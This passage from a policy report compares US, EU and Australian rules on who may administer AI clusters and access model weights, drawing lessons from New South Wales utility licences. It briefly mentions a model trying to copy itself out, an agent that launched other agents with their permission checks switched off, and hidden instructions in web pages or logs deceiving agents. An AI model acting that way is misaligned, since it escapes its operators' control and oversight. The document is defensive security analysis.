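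The ban covers systems, whatever they contain, so a copy of a model in the Pentagon's cloud should have the same protection as any other file there. A copy of the same weights on the developer's own training cluster lacks that protection, even though a thief could use either one.

Another part of the act, which may eventually matter more to AI companies, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The act's definition of that AI includes model weights. The framework must address insider threats, tampering and theft. The Pentagon is to apply it through contracts, so a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon would have no duty under it.

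### The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data

The Justice Department's data security rule, in force since 8 April 2025, limits access to Americans' sensitive data by people and companies linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It applies above certain quantities, such as human genome data on more than 100 people, or health or financial data on more than 10,000. But it covers some data about government staff and sites in any quantity.

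The rule bans some transactions, including the sale of such data to a covered person. It allows others, such as employment and supplier contracts, if the American company meets security requirements written by the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. For example, a developer whose training data contains the medical records of 20,000 Americans could have a contractor in Shanghai administer the storage only if it met those requirements, which include access controls and measures, such as encryption, that prevent the contractor from reading the records. The developer would also need a yearly audit.

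The Justice Department defines access much more broadly than BIS defines a release. Its definition includes the ability to read, copy, decrypt or alter the data, whether or not the person ever does so, and therefore covers a storage administrator with full rights from the first day. The rule also classifies people mainly by where they live and whom they work for. A Chinese citizen working in California counts as a US person, and so does an American working in Shanghai.

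Model weights are not on the rule's list of sensitive data, but the rule can still cover them indirectly if the model can reproduce the personal data it was trained on. The department gives the example of a chatbot that was trained on bulk personal data and can disclose it in its answers. If a company knows this and sells access to covered persons, the department treats the sale as a banned sale of data. The same reasoning would probably apply if covered persons received the weights themselves. A developer that removed personal data before training would have no duty under this rule, even though its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

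The three sets of rules would treat the same administrators differently. The table assumes that each administrator could read a model or data that the relevant rule protects.

| Administrator | June 2026 directive | Pentagon cloud ban | Justice Department data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American on the developer's staff, working from Shanghai | Covered, because the model would reach China | Covered | Not covered |
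| Chinese citizen in San Francisco on a work visa | Covered, as a deemed export | Not covered, though other Pentagon rules may exclude the person | Not covered |
| Chinese citizen living in Shanghai | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese citizen in San Francisco with permanent residence | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the administrator living in Shanghai with Chinese citizenship is covered by all three.

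### State laws on the security of weights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to require large AI developers to describe how they protect their model weights. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in the withdrawn federal rule. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". "Unreleased model weights" probably includes the weights of a model that customers use through a product, since those weights remain private.

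The law does not mention administrators, but "internal parties" must include them. It also does not mention contractors, foreign nationals or where people connect from. It sets no minimum level of protection, so each company decides what to promise. Breaking a published promise, such as two-person approval for access to weights, can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That gives careful developers a reason to describe their controls vaguely. They may also remove details from the published version to protect their security.

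Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an administrator copied an entire model and sold it abroad, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that provision unless it led to death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026, and it now largely follows California's law. Developers must have a safety framework that covers the security of weights, and they have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Like California, New York lets developers choose their controls and has no rule about an administrator's location. Developers in Illinois should check whether that state's measure, SB 315, sets a minimum standard and whether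 theft alone triggers a report.

### The European code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, and for the physical infrastructure they run on. This category covers the most capable models and normally starts at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

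A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Providers can choose whether to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon did, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the measures on weights. That chapter is far more specific than the state laws. A signatory should:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
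- control access on those devices and raise an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged one;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and protect them in use with confidential computing;
- limit physical access to the people who need it;
- run background checks on staff and contractors who can read or change the weights, or who might reasonably gain that ability.

The code's background checks extend to people who could reach the systems that manage access. That description fits identity and key administrators well, so the code comes closer than any of the American laws to naming them. Signatories must also consider insider threats, including the possibility that a model will try to copy itself out.

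The code calls for signatories to record where the weights are but does not limit where people with access to them may be, so a European provider could employ an administrator in any country, provided the person passed the checks and the other controls worked. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. This is sensible for confidential computing, given the gaps in current chips, but it makes compliance harder for outsiders to judge.

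Theft alone does trigger a report in Europe. Under the code, a signatory has five days to tell the Commission's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights. A developer that operates in both California and Europe might therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft that it could lawfully keep from California's government.

### Remote access to chips

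The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the remote use of items subject to export rules. The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries, not the gaps described above. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law as of November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

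Before Congress acted, BIS issued a rule on 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale gives the threshold as 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each, a tiny number compared with the largest training clusters. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for the whole rule, because BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it needed new powers.

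Neither the bill nor the rule has criteria for who administers a cluster. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s in Norway, the data centre would exceed the threshold even if only Norwegians ran the machines. If an American developer rented the same chips and the Norwegian operator used technicians in Shanghai to maintain them, the threshold would not apply, even though those technicians might be able to access the developer's weights.

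The table lists the duties in force in December 2026, along with New York's, which begin in January.

| Duty | Person bound | Enforcer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a licence before releasing controlled technology to a foreign person | Anyone in the United States who holds it | BIS | The control list has no entry for model weights; sabotage is not a release |
| Get a licence after receiving an "is informed" letter | The company named in the letter | BIS | Anthropic's lasted 18 days, and other developers had no duty under it |
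| Keep people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of Pentagon cloud systems | The Defense Department and its cloud suppliers | Defense Department | Does not cover a developer's own clusters |
| Restrict access to bulk personal data by people linked to six countries | US companies and individuals | Justice Department | Covers weights only if they can reveal the data |
| Publish and follow a framework for securing weights (SB 53) | Large developers | California attorney general | No minimum standard; no report of a theft that injures nobody |
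| Publish and follow a similar framework (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Large developers | New York attorney general | No minimum standard; no rule on location |
| Protect the most capable models and their infrastructure (AI Act and code of practice) | Providers of those models in the EU; the code binds only signatories | European Commission | No limit on the country an administrator works from |
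| Get a licence for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | BIS | Does not ask who administers the machines |

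## How do AI developers differ from licensed utilities?

New South Wales wrote its remote-access rules for companies that own their networks, charge customers who have no alternative, and need a state licence to operate. AI developers usually share none of these features. Some of the rules would still work for them, but others would be impossible to follow or would have no one to enforce them.

### What a licence adds

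A company needs a licence to run an electricity network in New South Wales, and it can lose that licence. Cancellation is difficult in practice because someone else would have to keep the power on, so the government's lesser powers over licence holders probably matter more. The energy minister can change the conditions by signing a document. The July 2025 version of Essential Energy's conditions was the fourth change, according to IPART. IPART's *Distributor Licence Endeavour Energy Network Operator Partnership* (2026) keeps the critical infrastructure conditions and adds new ones on other subjects. IPART can also order an audit at any time, at the company's expense.

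A licence also lets the regulator and the company agree on gradual compliance. Essential Energy's *Cost pass through application* (2021) says the company could not comply immediately when it received the conditions in 2019. It wrote a 31-step plan, which IPART approved, and counted as compliant until June 2024 as long as it followed the plan. An inspection of its sites found 369 physical security risks, of which 281 related to the new conditions. Staff were using 1,850 mechanical keys that nobody could deactivate remotely if lost. A developer doing a similar inspection might find forgotten accounts and copies of weights.

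The United States, the European Union and Australia do not require a licence like a utility's to train an AI model, so an access rule for developers needs its own penalties, auditors and method of revision. It also needs a realistic timetable. Essential Energy had five years to change its systems, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 export directive.

### Territory, continuity and captive customers

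Essential Energy can't move its power lines to New Zealand. Its licence defines the district where it may operate. If it runs equipment in a neighbouring company's district, it must keep a record detailed enough to identify and locate each item.

A developer can copy weights to another country in minutes, and often has good reason to, such as serving customers there. A rule that only people in Australia may administer a cluster would protect the Australian copy, but an administrator elsewhere could steal an identical one. The rule therefore has to cover every copy of the weights. The record of equipment outside the district is a useful model, because the company must remove an item's details when it permanently disconnects the item. Before removing a copy's entry from a register of weights, a developer would also need evidence that staff had deleted the copy.

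Developers can also choose where to train. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with less oversight, and they think many countries would have to adopt their proposal for supervision through cloud providers for it to work. A strict rule in one country might reduce training there without making any weights safer.

The utility rules are mainly meant to keep the power on. The older conditions defined critical infrastructure by the harm that would follow if it were "destroyed, degraded or rendered unavailable for an extended period". Under Essential Energy's licence, outages on a line of 500 kilometres or more can average 2,688 minutes (about 45 hours) per customer over 12 months before the company has to investigate, excluding planned work and days of exceptional disruption. A regulator can set such a limit because power can be restored, but there is no equivalent limit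 for stolen weights, since a thief needs only one copy.

Utilities and operators of AI training clusters should respond differently when an access control fails. If a jump host stops working, a utility may need another way to reach its equipment and prevent a blackout. A training cluster can usually stay closed to remote access until staff repair the jump host, although idle chips are expensive. A cluster that serves hospitals or banks is more like a utility, so an access rule should treat it differently from a training cluster.

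Another reason IPART gives for regulating networks is that customers who are unhappy with a network's security cannot switch to another. Many customers of AI developers can switch, but they can't see how many administrators have access to the weights. They do notice high prices and slow releases. A developer that accepted strict limits alone could lose business to a less careful competitor, so a rule would work better if it applied to all leading developers at about the same time.

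### Who pays for compliance

Essential Energy's customers paid for much of its work to meet the licence conditions. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which is separate from IPART, decides how much revenue the company may collect over each five-year period. If certain unexpected events, such as a new legal duty, raise its costs in any year by more than 1% of its annual revenue requirement, the company can ask to recover the extra cost through higher network charges.

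Essential Energy applied in September 2021. It expected to spend an extra A$39.7 million over five years, with A$30.7 million for cybersecurity and A$9 million for physical security. It asked for A$33.2 million in additional revenue, which was less than the planned spending partly because customers pay for long-lasting equipment over many years.

AER's *Determination Cost pass through Essential Energy's Critical Infrastructure Licence Conditions* (2022) considers three questions about each cost:

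1. Did it arise only because of the new conditions?
2. Was it part of ordinary business, or already included in the approved revenue?
3. Could the company have reduced it?

The company gave the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) a confidential list of its cybersecurity work, including controls on remote access and the return of sensitive data to Australia. The AER matched every item to a step in the approved plan and accepted the costs. It rejected A$4.5 million for tree trimming, contingencies and fences at 18 high-risk sites because it could not clearly separate these from ordinary business costs.

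On 31 March 2022, the AER allowed Essential Energy to recover A$30.6 million over two years. It estimated that this would add A$11 a year to a household's bill and A$41 to a small business's. In its *Submission to Essential Energy's Cost Pass Through Application*, the Australian consumer group PIAC had supported the recovery of efficient costs.

Essential Energy paid for some of the work itself, including writing the plan, extra audits and staff training. It also reduced its claim by A$387,000 because better security should mean fewer break-ins. It assumed 25 fewer guard call-outs a month at A$250 each and three fewer fence repairs at A$1,500 each, for three years:

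(25 × 250 + 3 × 1,500) × 36 = 387,000

A developer has to pay for security from its own revenue or investors' money. At the exchange rate used in Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for 'national interest' data centres*, A$39.7 million is about US$27 million, or roughly a seventh of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A large developer could afford that. But the comparison leaves out disruption to work, such as researchers waiting for approvals or an overseas team losing access, which may be the largest burden for a developer. A utility's engineers also lose time to security controls, but its revenue is much more predictable. Essential Energy can recover A$6,309.9 million from customers over 2024–29, according to its *Australian Energy Regulator (AER) Final Decision*.

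A government that subsidised developers' security could use the AER's three questions to avoid paying for controls the developers would have bought anyway. It would also need confidential access to their budgets.

### Who has the duty on a rented cluster

IPART's licence conditions require Essential Energy to ensure that it and every other operator of its network follow the critical infrastructure conditions. The government can therefore hold the licence holder responsible even if another company does the work.

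Controlling administrative access would be harder for a developer that rents its cluster. The cloud provider may be much larger than the developer and have thousands of other customers, so the developer can't simply tell it who should maintain the control plane. If a rule applied only to the developer, its effect would depend on what the developer could negotiate in its contract. Applying the rule only to the provider would leave out the developer's own administrators, who may be able to read the weights.

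Heim and colleagues suggested four roles for cloud providers in AI regulation: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They compare this with aviation, where airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding. Their 2024 proposal built on a US executive order that the government has since revoked, but the same roles could apply to administrative access.

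Securing the infrastructure and keeping records should be the easiest, since the provider already controls the hardware and can log its own staff. Verifying the developer's administrators is harder because the provider might need to read their session logs, and its employees would then learn more about the system they are supposed to protect. Enforcement is also awkward if the provider owns part of the developer or is the same company. Heim and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that companies should not escape the rules by classifying their computing as internal.

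A practical solution is to give each duty to the company that controls the relevant layer. The provider would be responsible for the control plane, the management controllers and its own staff, and the developer for the identity system, the encryption keys and everyone it allows to read the weights. The developer should also be responsible for any gaps, because it decides where the weights go. An auditor would need access to both companies, because otherwise each could blame the other for a problem and neither would have to explain it.

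### International staff and AI agents

A utility can find most of its control-room staff locally, but AI developers recruit researchers from around the world, so a residence rule would exclude more of the people who built the system. AI systems also change much faster than a utility's. New South Wales requires senior officers to approve each foreign repairer, which is manageable when a relay occasionally breaks. AI researchers change code daily and may need different permissions within the same day. Senior officers who had to approve every change would either delay the work or stop reading the requests. They could instead approve types of task in advance and review only unusual or dangerous tasks individually.

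AI agents make individual approval even less practical. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents at a time were working on one of its internal platforms. Many of them may have had very limited permissions, so they were not necessarily all administrators. But if each agent made one request a day and a person spent two minutes checking it, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, which is a full day's work for 125 people.

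A residence rule does not fit an agent because an agent does not live anywhere. If an engineer in London asks an agent running in Oregon to repair a cluster in Ohio, the connection comes from within the United States, but the instruction comes from abroad. A rule that checked only the agent's location would have the same weakness as Microsoft's digital escorts. An outsider might also influence the cluster without signing in, by hiding an instruction in a web page or error log that the agent reads.

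Security clearances are also unsuitable for AI agents, because an agent has no bank account or relatives to investigate and the prospect of prison doesn't deter it. Testing an agent's behaviour is more useful, but the results may not apply after the developer updates the model or gives it new instructions. A background check in New South Wales can be up to ten years old, but a developer might replace a model within months.

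Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so one test can provide evidence about all of them, but a single flaw may also affect them all. If two of these agents have to approve the copying of weights, the same hidden instruction could deceive both, so a human should give at least one of the approvals.

An organisation could set rules for agents based on facts it can check:

- the person who assigned the task and is responsible for it;
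- the model version and instructions the agent uses;
- the machine on which it runs;
- the files and commands its credential allows;
- the time when the credential expires.

It should also prevent an agent from giving another agent more access than it has itself. The incident in which one of Anthropic's agents started others with their permission checks switched off shows why this is necessary.

### Applying the New South Wales duties to a developer

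The table applies the critical infrastructure conditions in IPART's licence to an AI developer. A duty "carries over" if the developer could follow it with only a change of names. It "needs rewriting" if its purpose still makes sense but its wording does not. It "fails" if following it would be impossible or would put weights at risk.

| Duty | Result | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agree exceptions with the federal government | Needs rewriting | A law must name an authority that understands AI systems |
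| Maintain the system from within the country | Needs rewriting | Developers have clusters in several countries |
| Buy or service components abroad only if necessary and approved | Needs rewriting | Most advanced chips come from abroad; drives that held weights need secure erasure before they leave |
| Operate and control the system only from within the country | Fails as a general rule | It would stop foreign teams doing harmless work and does not cover agents properly |
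| Have no connection that lets anyone abroad control the system | Needs rewriting | Customers abroad must be able to use a model without being able to administer it |
| Notify the government before outsourcing operation or control | Carries over | The notice should go to whichever authority supervises developers |
| Have two vetted directors who are resident citizens | Carries over | It is easy to follow but places no limits on ordinary administrators |
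| Have resident, vetted senior officers | Carries over | The officers should include those in charge of identity systems and keys |
| Keep sensitive data in the country | Needs rewriting | Weights need a list of approved sites, which may be in several countries |
| Let only authorised people access operational information | Carries over | The same rule can apply to weights |
| Share data with advisers, buyers and service providers | Fails for weights | A bidder for the company could receive a complete model |
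| Report, audit and certify compliance every year | Carries over | The authority also needs the power to order urgent audits |

The utility duties that also work for AI developers mostly concern accountability, while those that fail or need rewriting often depend on national borders. A government that wants to act soon could therefore require developers to undergo audits and name responsible officers before it decides which tasks people may do from abroad.

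Developers need some government help even with the duties that carry over from utilities. Australian applicants for a security clearance need a sponsoring agency, so a developer without government work may not be able to get clearances for its officers. The alternative is a background check through AusCheck, a federal screening scheme, which returns either "clear" or "adverse findings". The check includes a national security assessment that a private company can't reproduce by searching public records.

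The exceptions for sharing data are more dangerous for weights than for most utility data, because a buyer who receives weights has the product itself. A buyer who reads a network's old operating manual still needs a way into the network. During a sale, the developer could let bidders test the model through its ordinary interface without transferring the weights.

### What could replace a licence

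Australia has used the planning of new data centres as one substitute for licensing. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, published on 23 March 2026, covers five subjects: the national interest, energy, water, skills and research. Under the national interest, operators should protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions and restrict physical and digital access to people "with a right to it". The document does not define that right or specify where administrators may work.

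The expectations are not legally binding, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* (2026), but energy-intensive proposals that do not closely match them will not receive priority in federal assessment. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin considers them "effectively mandatory" as policy because projects that ignore them are unlikely to progress, although governments still have to develop the approval process. That description may be too strong for the access expectation, because officials can compare energy plans before construction but may find it harder to judge who will administer a site several years later.

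Losing priority could still be expensive. At the rental price of $3 per chip per hour used earlier, 10,000 fully rented chips would earn $21.6 million in a 30-day month. An operator would accept many security conditions to avoid a few months' delay. But this pressure is greatest before the site opens, and the expectations apply only to new or expanded developments.

The expectations leave existing law in place, including the federal Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. That Act covers data storage and processing as well as electricity, so some data-centre operators may already have duties under it. The Australian Government also expects large computing providers to employ engineers and researchers in Australia when they make major investments. The government presents this as a way to build local expertise, but the hiring could also make it easier to find qualified administrators onshore.

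Other levers reach different companies and work at different times.

| Lever | Who it can bind | What happens after a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Developers and cloud providers that sell to the government | The government can withhold payment or end the contract | A company can choose not to sell to the government |
| Data-centre approvals | Operators of new or expanded sites | Enforceable conditions could bring penalties; Australia's expectations affect priority | Existing sites and changes of tenant may escape |
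| Export licences | Companies that need permission to send chips or technology abroad | The government can refuse further exports and impose penalties | A purely domestic cluster may not need a licence |
| Required audits | Every company that a law covers | Depends on the powers the law gives the regulator | An audit needs clear rules to test against |
| Voluntary commitments | Companies that agree to them | Bad publicity, unless another law makes the promise enforceable | The company can change or withdraw its promise |

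Procurement is probably the quickest of these for a government to use, because it can put access rules in its next contract. The contract should cover every copy of the weights, not only the government's, to avoid the gap in the Pentagon's cloud ban. A developer that earned only 2% of its revenue from the government might prefer to give up that business rather than comply. Smaller companies could find the cost of compliance harder to justify.

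Export licences can apply to foreign data centres that a domestic planning authority cannot regulate. Before allowing a large shipment of chips, a government could ask who will administer them and require the operator to report any changes to that arrangement. It would then have to inspect sites abroad or rely on another government to do so. The conditions would also need to still apply after a sale or a change of tenant, since the original exporter may no longer control the machines.

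Required audits come closest to a licence because they can cover every large developer and continue after a site opens. IPART's experience suggests that self-reporting is a poor substitute. Its security adviser proposed replacing part of the yearly audit with a copy of the report that utilities already send to the federal government. IPART refused because that report was unlikely to give it the same assurance as an independent audit. Federal secrecy rules might also have prevented the utilities from sharing it.

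A law on AI audits should therefore clearly permit the auditor and regulator to see confidential security information. It should also give the regulator a say in who does the audit, to make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient auditor. For Essential Energy's reliability audits, the company nominates an auditor, but IPART can reject that choice and nominate someone else.

Voluntary commitments can cover details that legislators do not yet understand. A company can revise them as its technology changes, but it can also weaken them when they become inconvenient. A government could make these commitments more useful by requiring developers to announce changes in advance and having auditors check whether developers kept the old commitment until the new one took effect.

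## Should offshore administration be banned, or allowed under conditions?

A government that finds a way to bind AI developers must still decide whether anyone abroad may administer their systems. Australia has debated this in detail, first for electricity networks and then, in 2026, for critical infrastructure generally.

### The dispute over virtual servicing

The New South Wales licences forbid anyone abroad from controlling an electricity network. When IPART, the regulator, reviewed the licences, its security consultant, CyberCX, proposed a narrow exception called "virtual servicing", in which an engineer abroad would work on equipment in a separate test environment. IPART rejected the proposal, and so did the CISC, the federal security centre.

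Under virtual servicing, the operator in the earlier example could remove the German manufacturer's faulty relay, connect it to an isolated test bench in Sydney and let the engineer in Germany log in to it. Staff would then close the connection, inspect the relay and reinstall it.

One argument for this is that the licence already allows something that looks riskier. With its senior officers' approval, the operator may ship the relay to Germany, where the manufacturer can replace the firmware with no Australian watching. On a test bench, the operator could record every command and stop the session, and would also save the shipping time.

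The arguments against using a test bench are mostly about its possible connection to the live network. A relay shipped to Germany gives nobody a route into that network, but a bench is safe only while it is kept separate. Staff may leave a cable in place after an urgent repair, or copy real passwords and network designs to the bench to make the test realistic. An auditor would have to establish that every operator's bench had stayed separate all year. Malicious firmware is a danger with either method, because staff reinstall the relay afterwards.

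A regulator that expects an attack to cost far more than regulation, as IPART does, will accept some slow repairs to keep the rule simple. Operators can still ask the CISC for a Protocol covering a particular remote repair. This is slower than a general permission, but it lets officials examine the supplier and the connection first.

### Australia's 2026 proposals

Unlike the licences, section 32 of the federal Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the Minister for Home Affairs order a company to do or stop doing something because of a security risk. The Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers in Part 3* (2026) explains why this power is hard to use. The minister first needs a formal adverse assessment of the company from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The minister must also be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal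 with the risk, which can lead to long legal arguments.

The department proposed replacing the formal assessment with tailored advice from ASIO. The minister would have to consider whether another regulator could handle the risk better, but would no longer have to rule this out before issuing a direction. The direction would still have to be reasonably necessary, and the minister would have to try negotiating in good faith first.

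The department's example could easily describe a company that hosts AI systems. In it, a large data storage provider serves several critical infrastructure operators and relies on an offshore service provider with links to a foreign state-owned enterprise. Officials try to negotiate tighter controls, but the talks stall and privileged access remains exposed. The minister then orders the company to move its privileged access functions back to Australia by a deadline and to obtain independent assurance of its access controls. The company can decide how to meet each milestone. Unlike the ban in New South Wales, this order would affect one company whose supplier had caused specific concern.

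A second, new power would let the minister impose lasting conditions on a company whose ownership, control or governance creates a material security risk. The milder examples of these conditions include vetting, logging and secure remote access. The strictest include "prohibitions on offshore access, support, or administration for critical systems".

Before imposing a condition, the minister would have to obtain ASIO's advice on the company, consider less intrusive measures, hear the company's views and consult other ministers. The minister would review each direction within 12 months and then at least every 24 months. A company could trigger an earlier review by reporting a relevant change, such as the sale of a foreign owner's stake. Courts could review the decision, but the government would not publish it.

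A third power would cover products that many companies use. In the department's example, a common brand of network equipment has an undocumented remote-access function, and the manufacturer refuses to let anyone verify its firmware. The minister could order a whole sector to stop buying the equipment, or to isolate it until companies can replace it. The same power might also work for a flaw in the management controllers of thousands of AI servers, which no data centre could fix alone.

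### What has become law

The Department of Home Affairs received 50 submissions. Its *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers in Part 3* describes support as generally conditional and explains how the government adjusted the proposal. For example, companies that comply in good faith with the new kinds of direction would be protected from damages claims. The summary does not make clear whether the possible conditions still include a ban on offshore administration. It lists access controls and segregation of systems, which could include such a ban.

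The threshold for imposing conditions may also have fallen. In March, the department required a material risk to the asset that also threatened national security. The later summary joins the two parts with "or", so a serious reliability problem alone might be enough, although the department still says the power is limited to national security risks.

The summary refers to a "proposed Bill", but the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to Ministerial Directions Powers* still calls the changes proposals and mentions no bill in Parliament. The new powers therefore do not appear to be law yet.

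New risk-management rules for electricity, gas, water and several other kinds of asset commenced on 10 June 2026, according to *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. A company must have a process to minimise or eliminate certain risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", including offshore or remote access to critical components and business-critical data. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre gives 10 June 2027 as the deadline for this requirement and 10 June 2028 for most of the rest. Gilbert + Tobin noted that the draft had allowed only six months for the first group of duties.

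These rules stop well short of a ban. An operator could probably comply by sending its foreign engineers through a monitored jump host. The vetting rules also allow for workers who remain abroad. People with access to critical components need a federal background check or a security clearance, but a company can admit someone who cannot obtain either if it records the risk and acts to reduce it. Corrs Chambers Westgarth reads this exception as a temporary measure while checks are pending, but it is unclear when the exception would end for an offshore worker who can never get an Australian check.

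The new rules do not cover data storage or processing assets, the category that would include most AI data centres. Those sites remain under the older, less specific risk-management rules. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the amending instrument, *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program)* (2026), as no longer in force since September. The duties probably have not lapsed, because Australian law normally repeals amending instruments automatically once they have changed the main rules, and the department describes the changes as "now in effect".

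A second round of proposals, in the Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), would change which data centres the Act covers and regulate some managed service providers directly. They were still proposals in late October, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *SOCI in space* (2026).

### The industry's objections

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) lobbies for the country's technology industry, whose members would lose contracts or have to pay for local teams under a ban. AIIA's *Submission on Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers in Part 3* asks the government to remove offshore bans from the conditions power. It argues that modern software and cloud services depend on global teams for round-the-clock support and access to specialists. A large supplier may already have an Australian-only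 service, but many smaller ones could not afford to run a second operation.

Small suppliers have fewer customers to share the cost of a support desk staffed around the clock. Keeping one person on the desk takes 168 hours a week, or 4.4 people working 38 hours each, and at least five once holidays and sickness are covered. Assuming each person costs A$250,000 a year, the desk costs A$1.25 million a year. A supplier with 50 Australian customers could recover this by charging each A$25,000 a year, but one with two customers would have to charge each A$625,000. On-call engineers would be cheaper but slower to respond.

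AIIA also points out that a direction to one company affects others. A supplier might have to change its support for several customers because of secret directions that it cannot read or verify, and those customers could make inconsistent demands. Because judicial review mainly tests whether the minister followed the law, a company could lose its challenge even if a cheaper control would have worked. AIIA therefore wants an independent review of the merits as well.

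BSA, the Business Software Alliance, has members with a more direct interest in AI, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In its response to the second round of proposals, BSA (2026) asked the government to regulate a service provider as an operator only if it has practical authority over the system and the customer materially depends on it. It also asked the government to confirm that an AI model's provider would not count as an operator merely because a customer uses the model to automate its work. This seems reasonable for a provider whose model only answers queries, but less convincing for one whose AI agent has permission to restart a power company's servers.

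NCC Group, a security consultancy, sells the kind of testing and independent assurance that it recommends, so it could profit from stricter rules. But NCC Group (2026) sets out both the benefits and the drawbacks of moving administrative access onshore. A company making this move would need a new system for managing privileged access and new contracts, and would have to recruit and train local staff. A specialised product may have no local equivalent. NCC Group declined to estimate how long the move would take because this depends on the company's systems and suppliers.

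The Department of Home Affairs found that submissions generally contained no cost figures, and it held further meetings to collect evidence. The industry's claim that a ban would be disproportionately expensive is therefore plausible but unproven.

### Would narrower measures be enough?

AIIA says the government could address concerns about offshore access through "more targeted means" already in its proposal. AIIA does not list them, but the department's examples include vetting, logging, network segmentation and secure remote access. These would help against a stolen password or a careless engineer, but less against an engineer whose government orders him to misuse his access, because he has already passed the vetting and can use the secure connection. Logs would help investigators afterwards, but the Australian police could not arrest him overseas.

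Contracts have a similar weakness. A customer can require a supplier to give privileged access only to staff in Australia, and NCC Group thinks such a clause would be easy to write. But it would be hard to enforce against a foreign state-linked company, which may be largely beyond the reach of Australian courts.

Two of AIIA's recommendations also overlap awkwardly. One would require the minister to show that less intrusive measures are insufficient before imposing a condition, which would already prevent an unnecessary ban. The other would stop the minister from using the conditions power to impose bans, which would matter only when the minister had shown that nothing less intrusive would work.

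Removing the power might not stop the minister from ordering companies to bring administrative access onshore, since the department's own example uses the reformed section 32 to do this. The March proposal sets no timetable for reviewing section 32 directions, so companies could face the same order without the regular reviews that come with a condition. AIIA has a better case for independent review and for consulting suppliers than for removing the power.

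### What a ban adds to other controls

NCC Group expects that moving privileged access onshore would remove a route that a foreign state could use for spying or sabotage, lower the risk to everyone who shares the supplier, and make attacks easier to detect and investigate under Australian law. None of the submissions measures these benefits, but a rough calculation can show what they depend on.

Suppose a cluster has 160 administrators at home and 40 in an office abroad. As in the earlier calculation, each administrator at home has a 0.1% chance per year of falling under an attacker's control. Each one abroad has a 0.5% chance because a foreign state can compel them. A ban would replace the 40 abroad with administrators at home.

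| Administrators | Chance of misuse if one person can act alone | Chance of misuse if two must agree, at least one of them at home |
|---|---|---|
| 160 at home, 40 abroad | 30% | 3.6% |
| 200 at home | 18% | 1.7% |

On these assumptions, requiring a second person in the home country reduces the risk much more than banning foreign administrators but letting domestic ones act alone. Adding the ban to the two-person rule still halves the remaining risk.

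The calculation treats each administrator separately, which understates the danger from a foreign state. If that state took control of the whole office, requiring two approvers from that office would offer no protection. If one approver had to be in the home country, the attacker would also need to control at least one of the 160 people there, and the chance of that is about 15%. A ban is therefore most valuable when a state could compel an entire team. If the office is in a friendly country with strong courts, a ban may add little.

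A ban also doesn't stop people who hide their location, as the North Korean workers did. It could make them harder to detect if a company relaxed its other checks because every login seemed to come from within the country.

### Which AI work needs access to weights

An expert abroad can do many jobs without reading a model's weights. The table shows the access each job normally requires, though this depends on how the developer built its systems.

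| Task | What the expert needs | Must the expert read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a cooling, storage or network fault | Error logs, measurements and diagnostic commands | No |
| Preparing new firmware | Technical details and a test machine | No |
| Moving a model to another site | The encrypted file | No |
| Testing a model or training it further | Software that runs the model | Usually not |
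| Finding out why training has become unstable | Training records, and sometimes values inside the model | Sometimes |
| Studying how a model works internally | Detailed readings of its weights and calculations | Usually, at least in part |
| Managing encryption keys or administrator accounts | Control of the keys or accounts | No, but the person could gain the ability |

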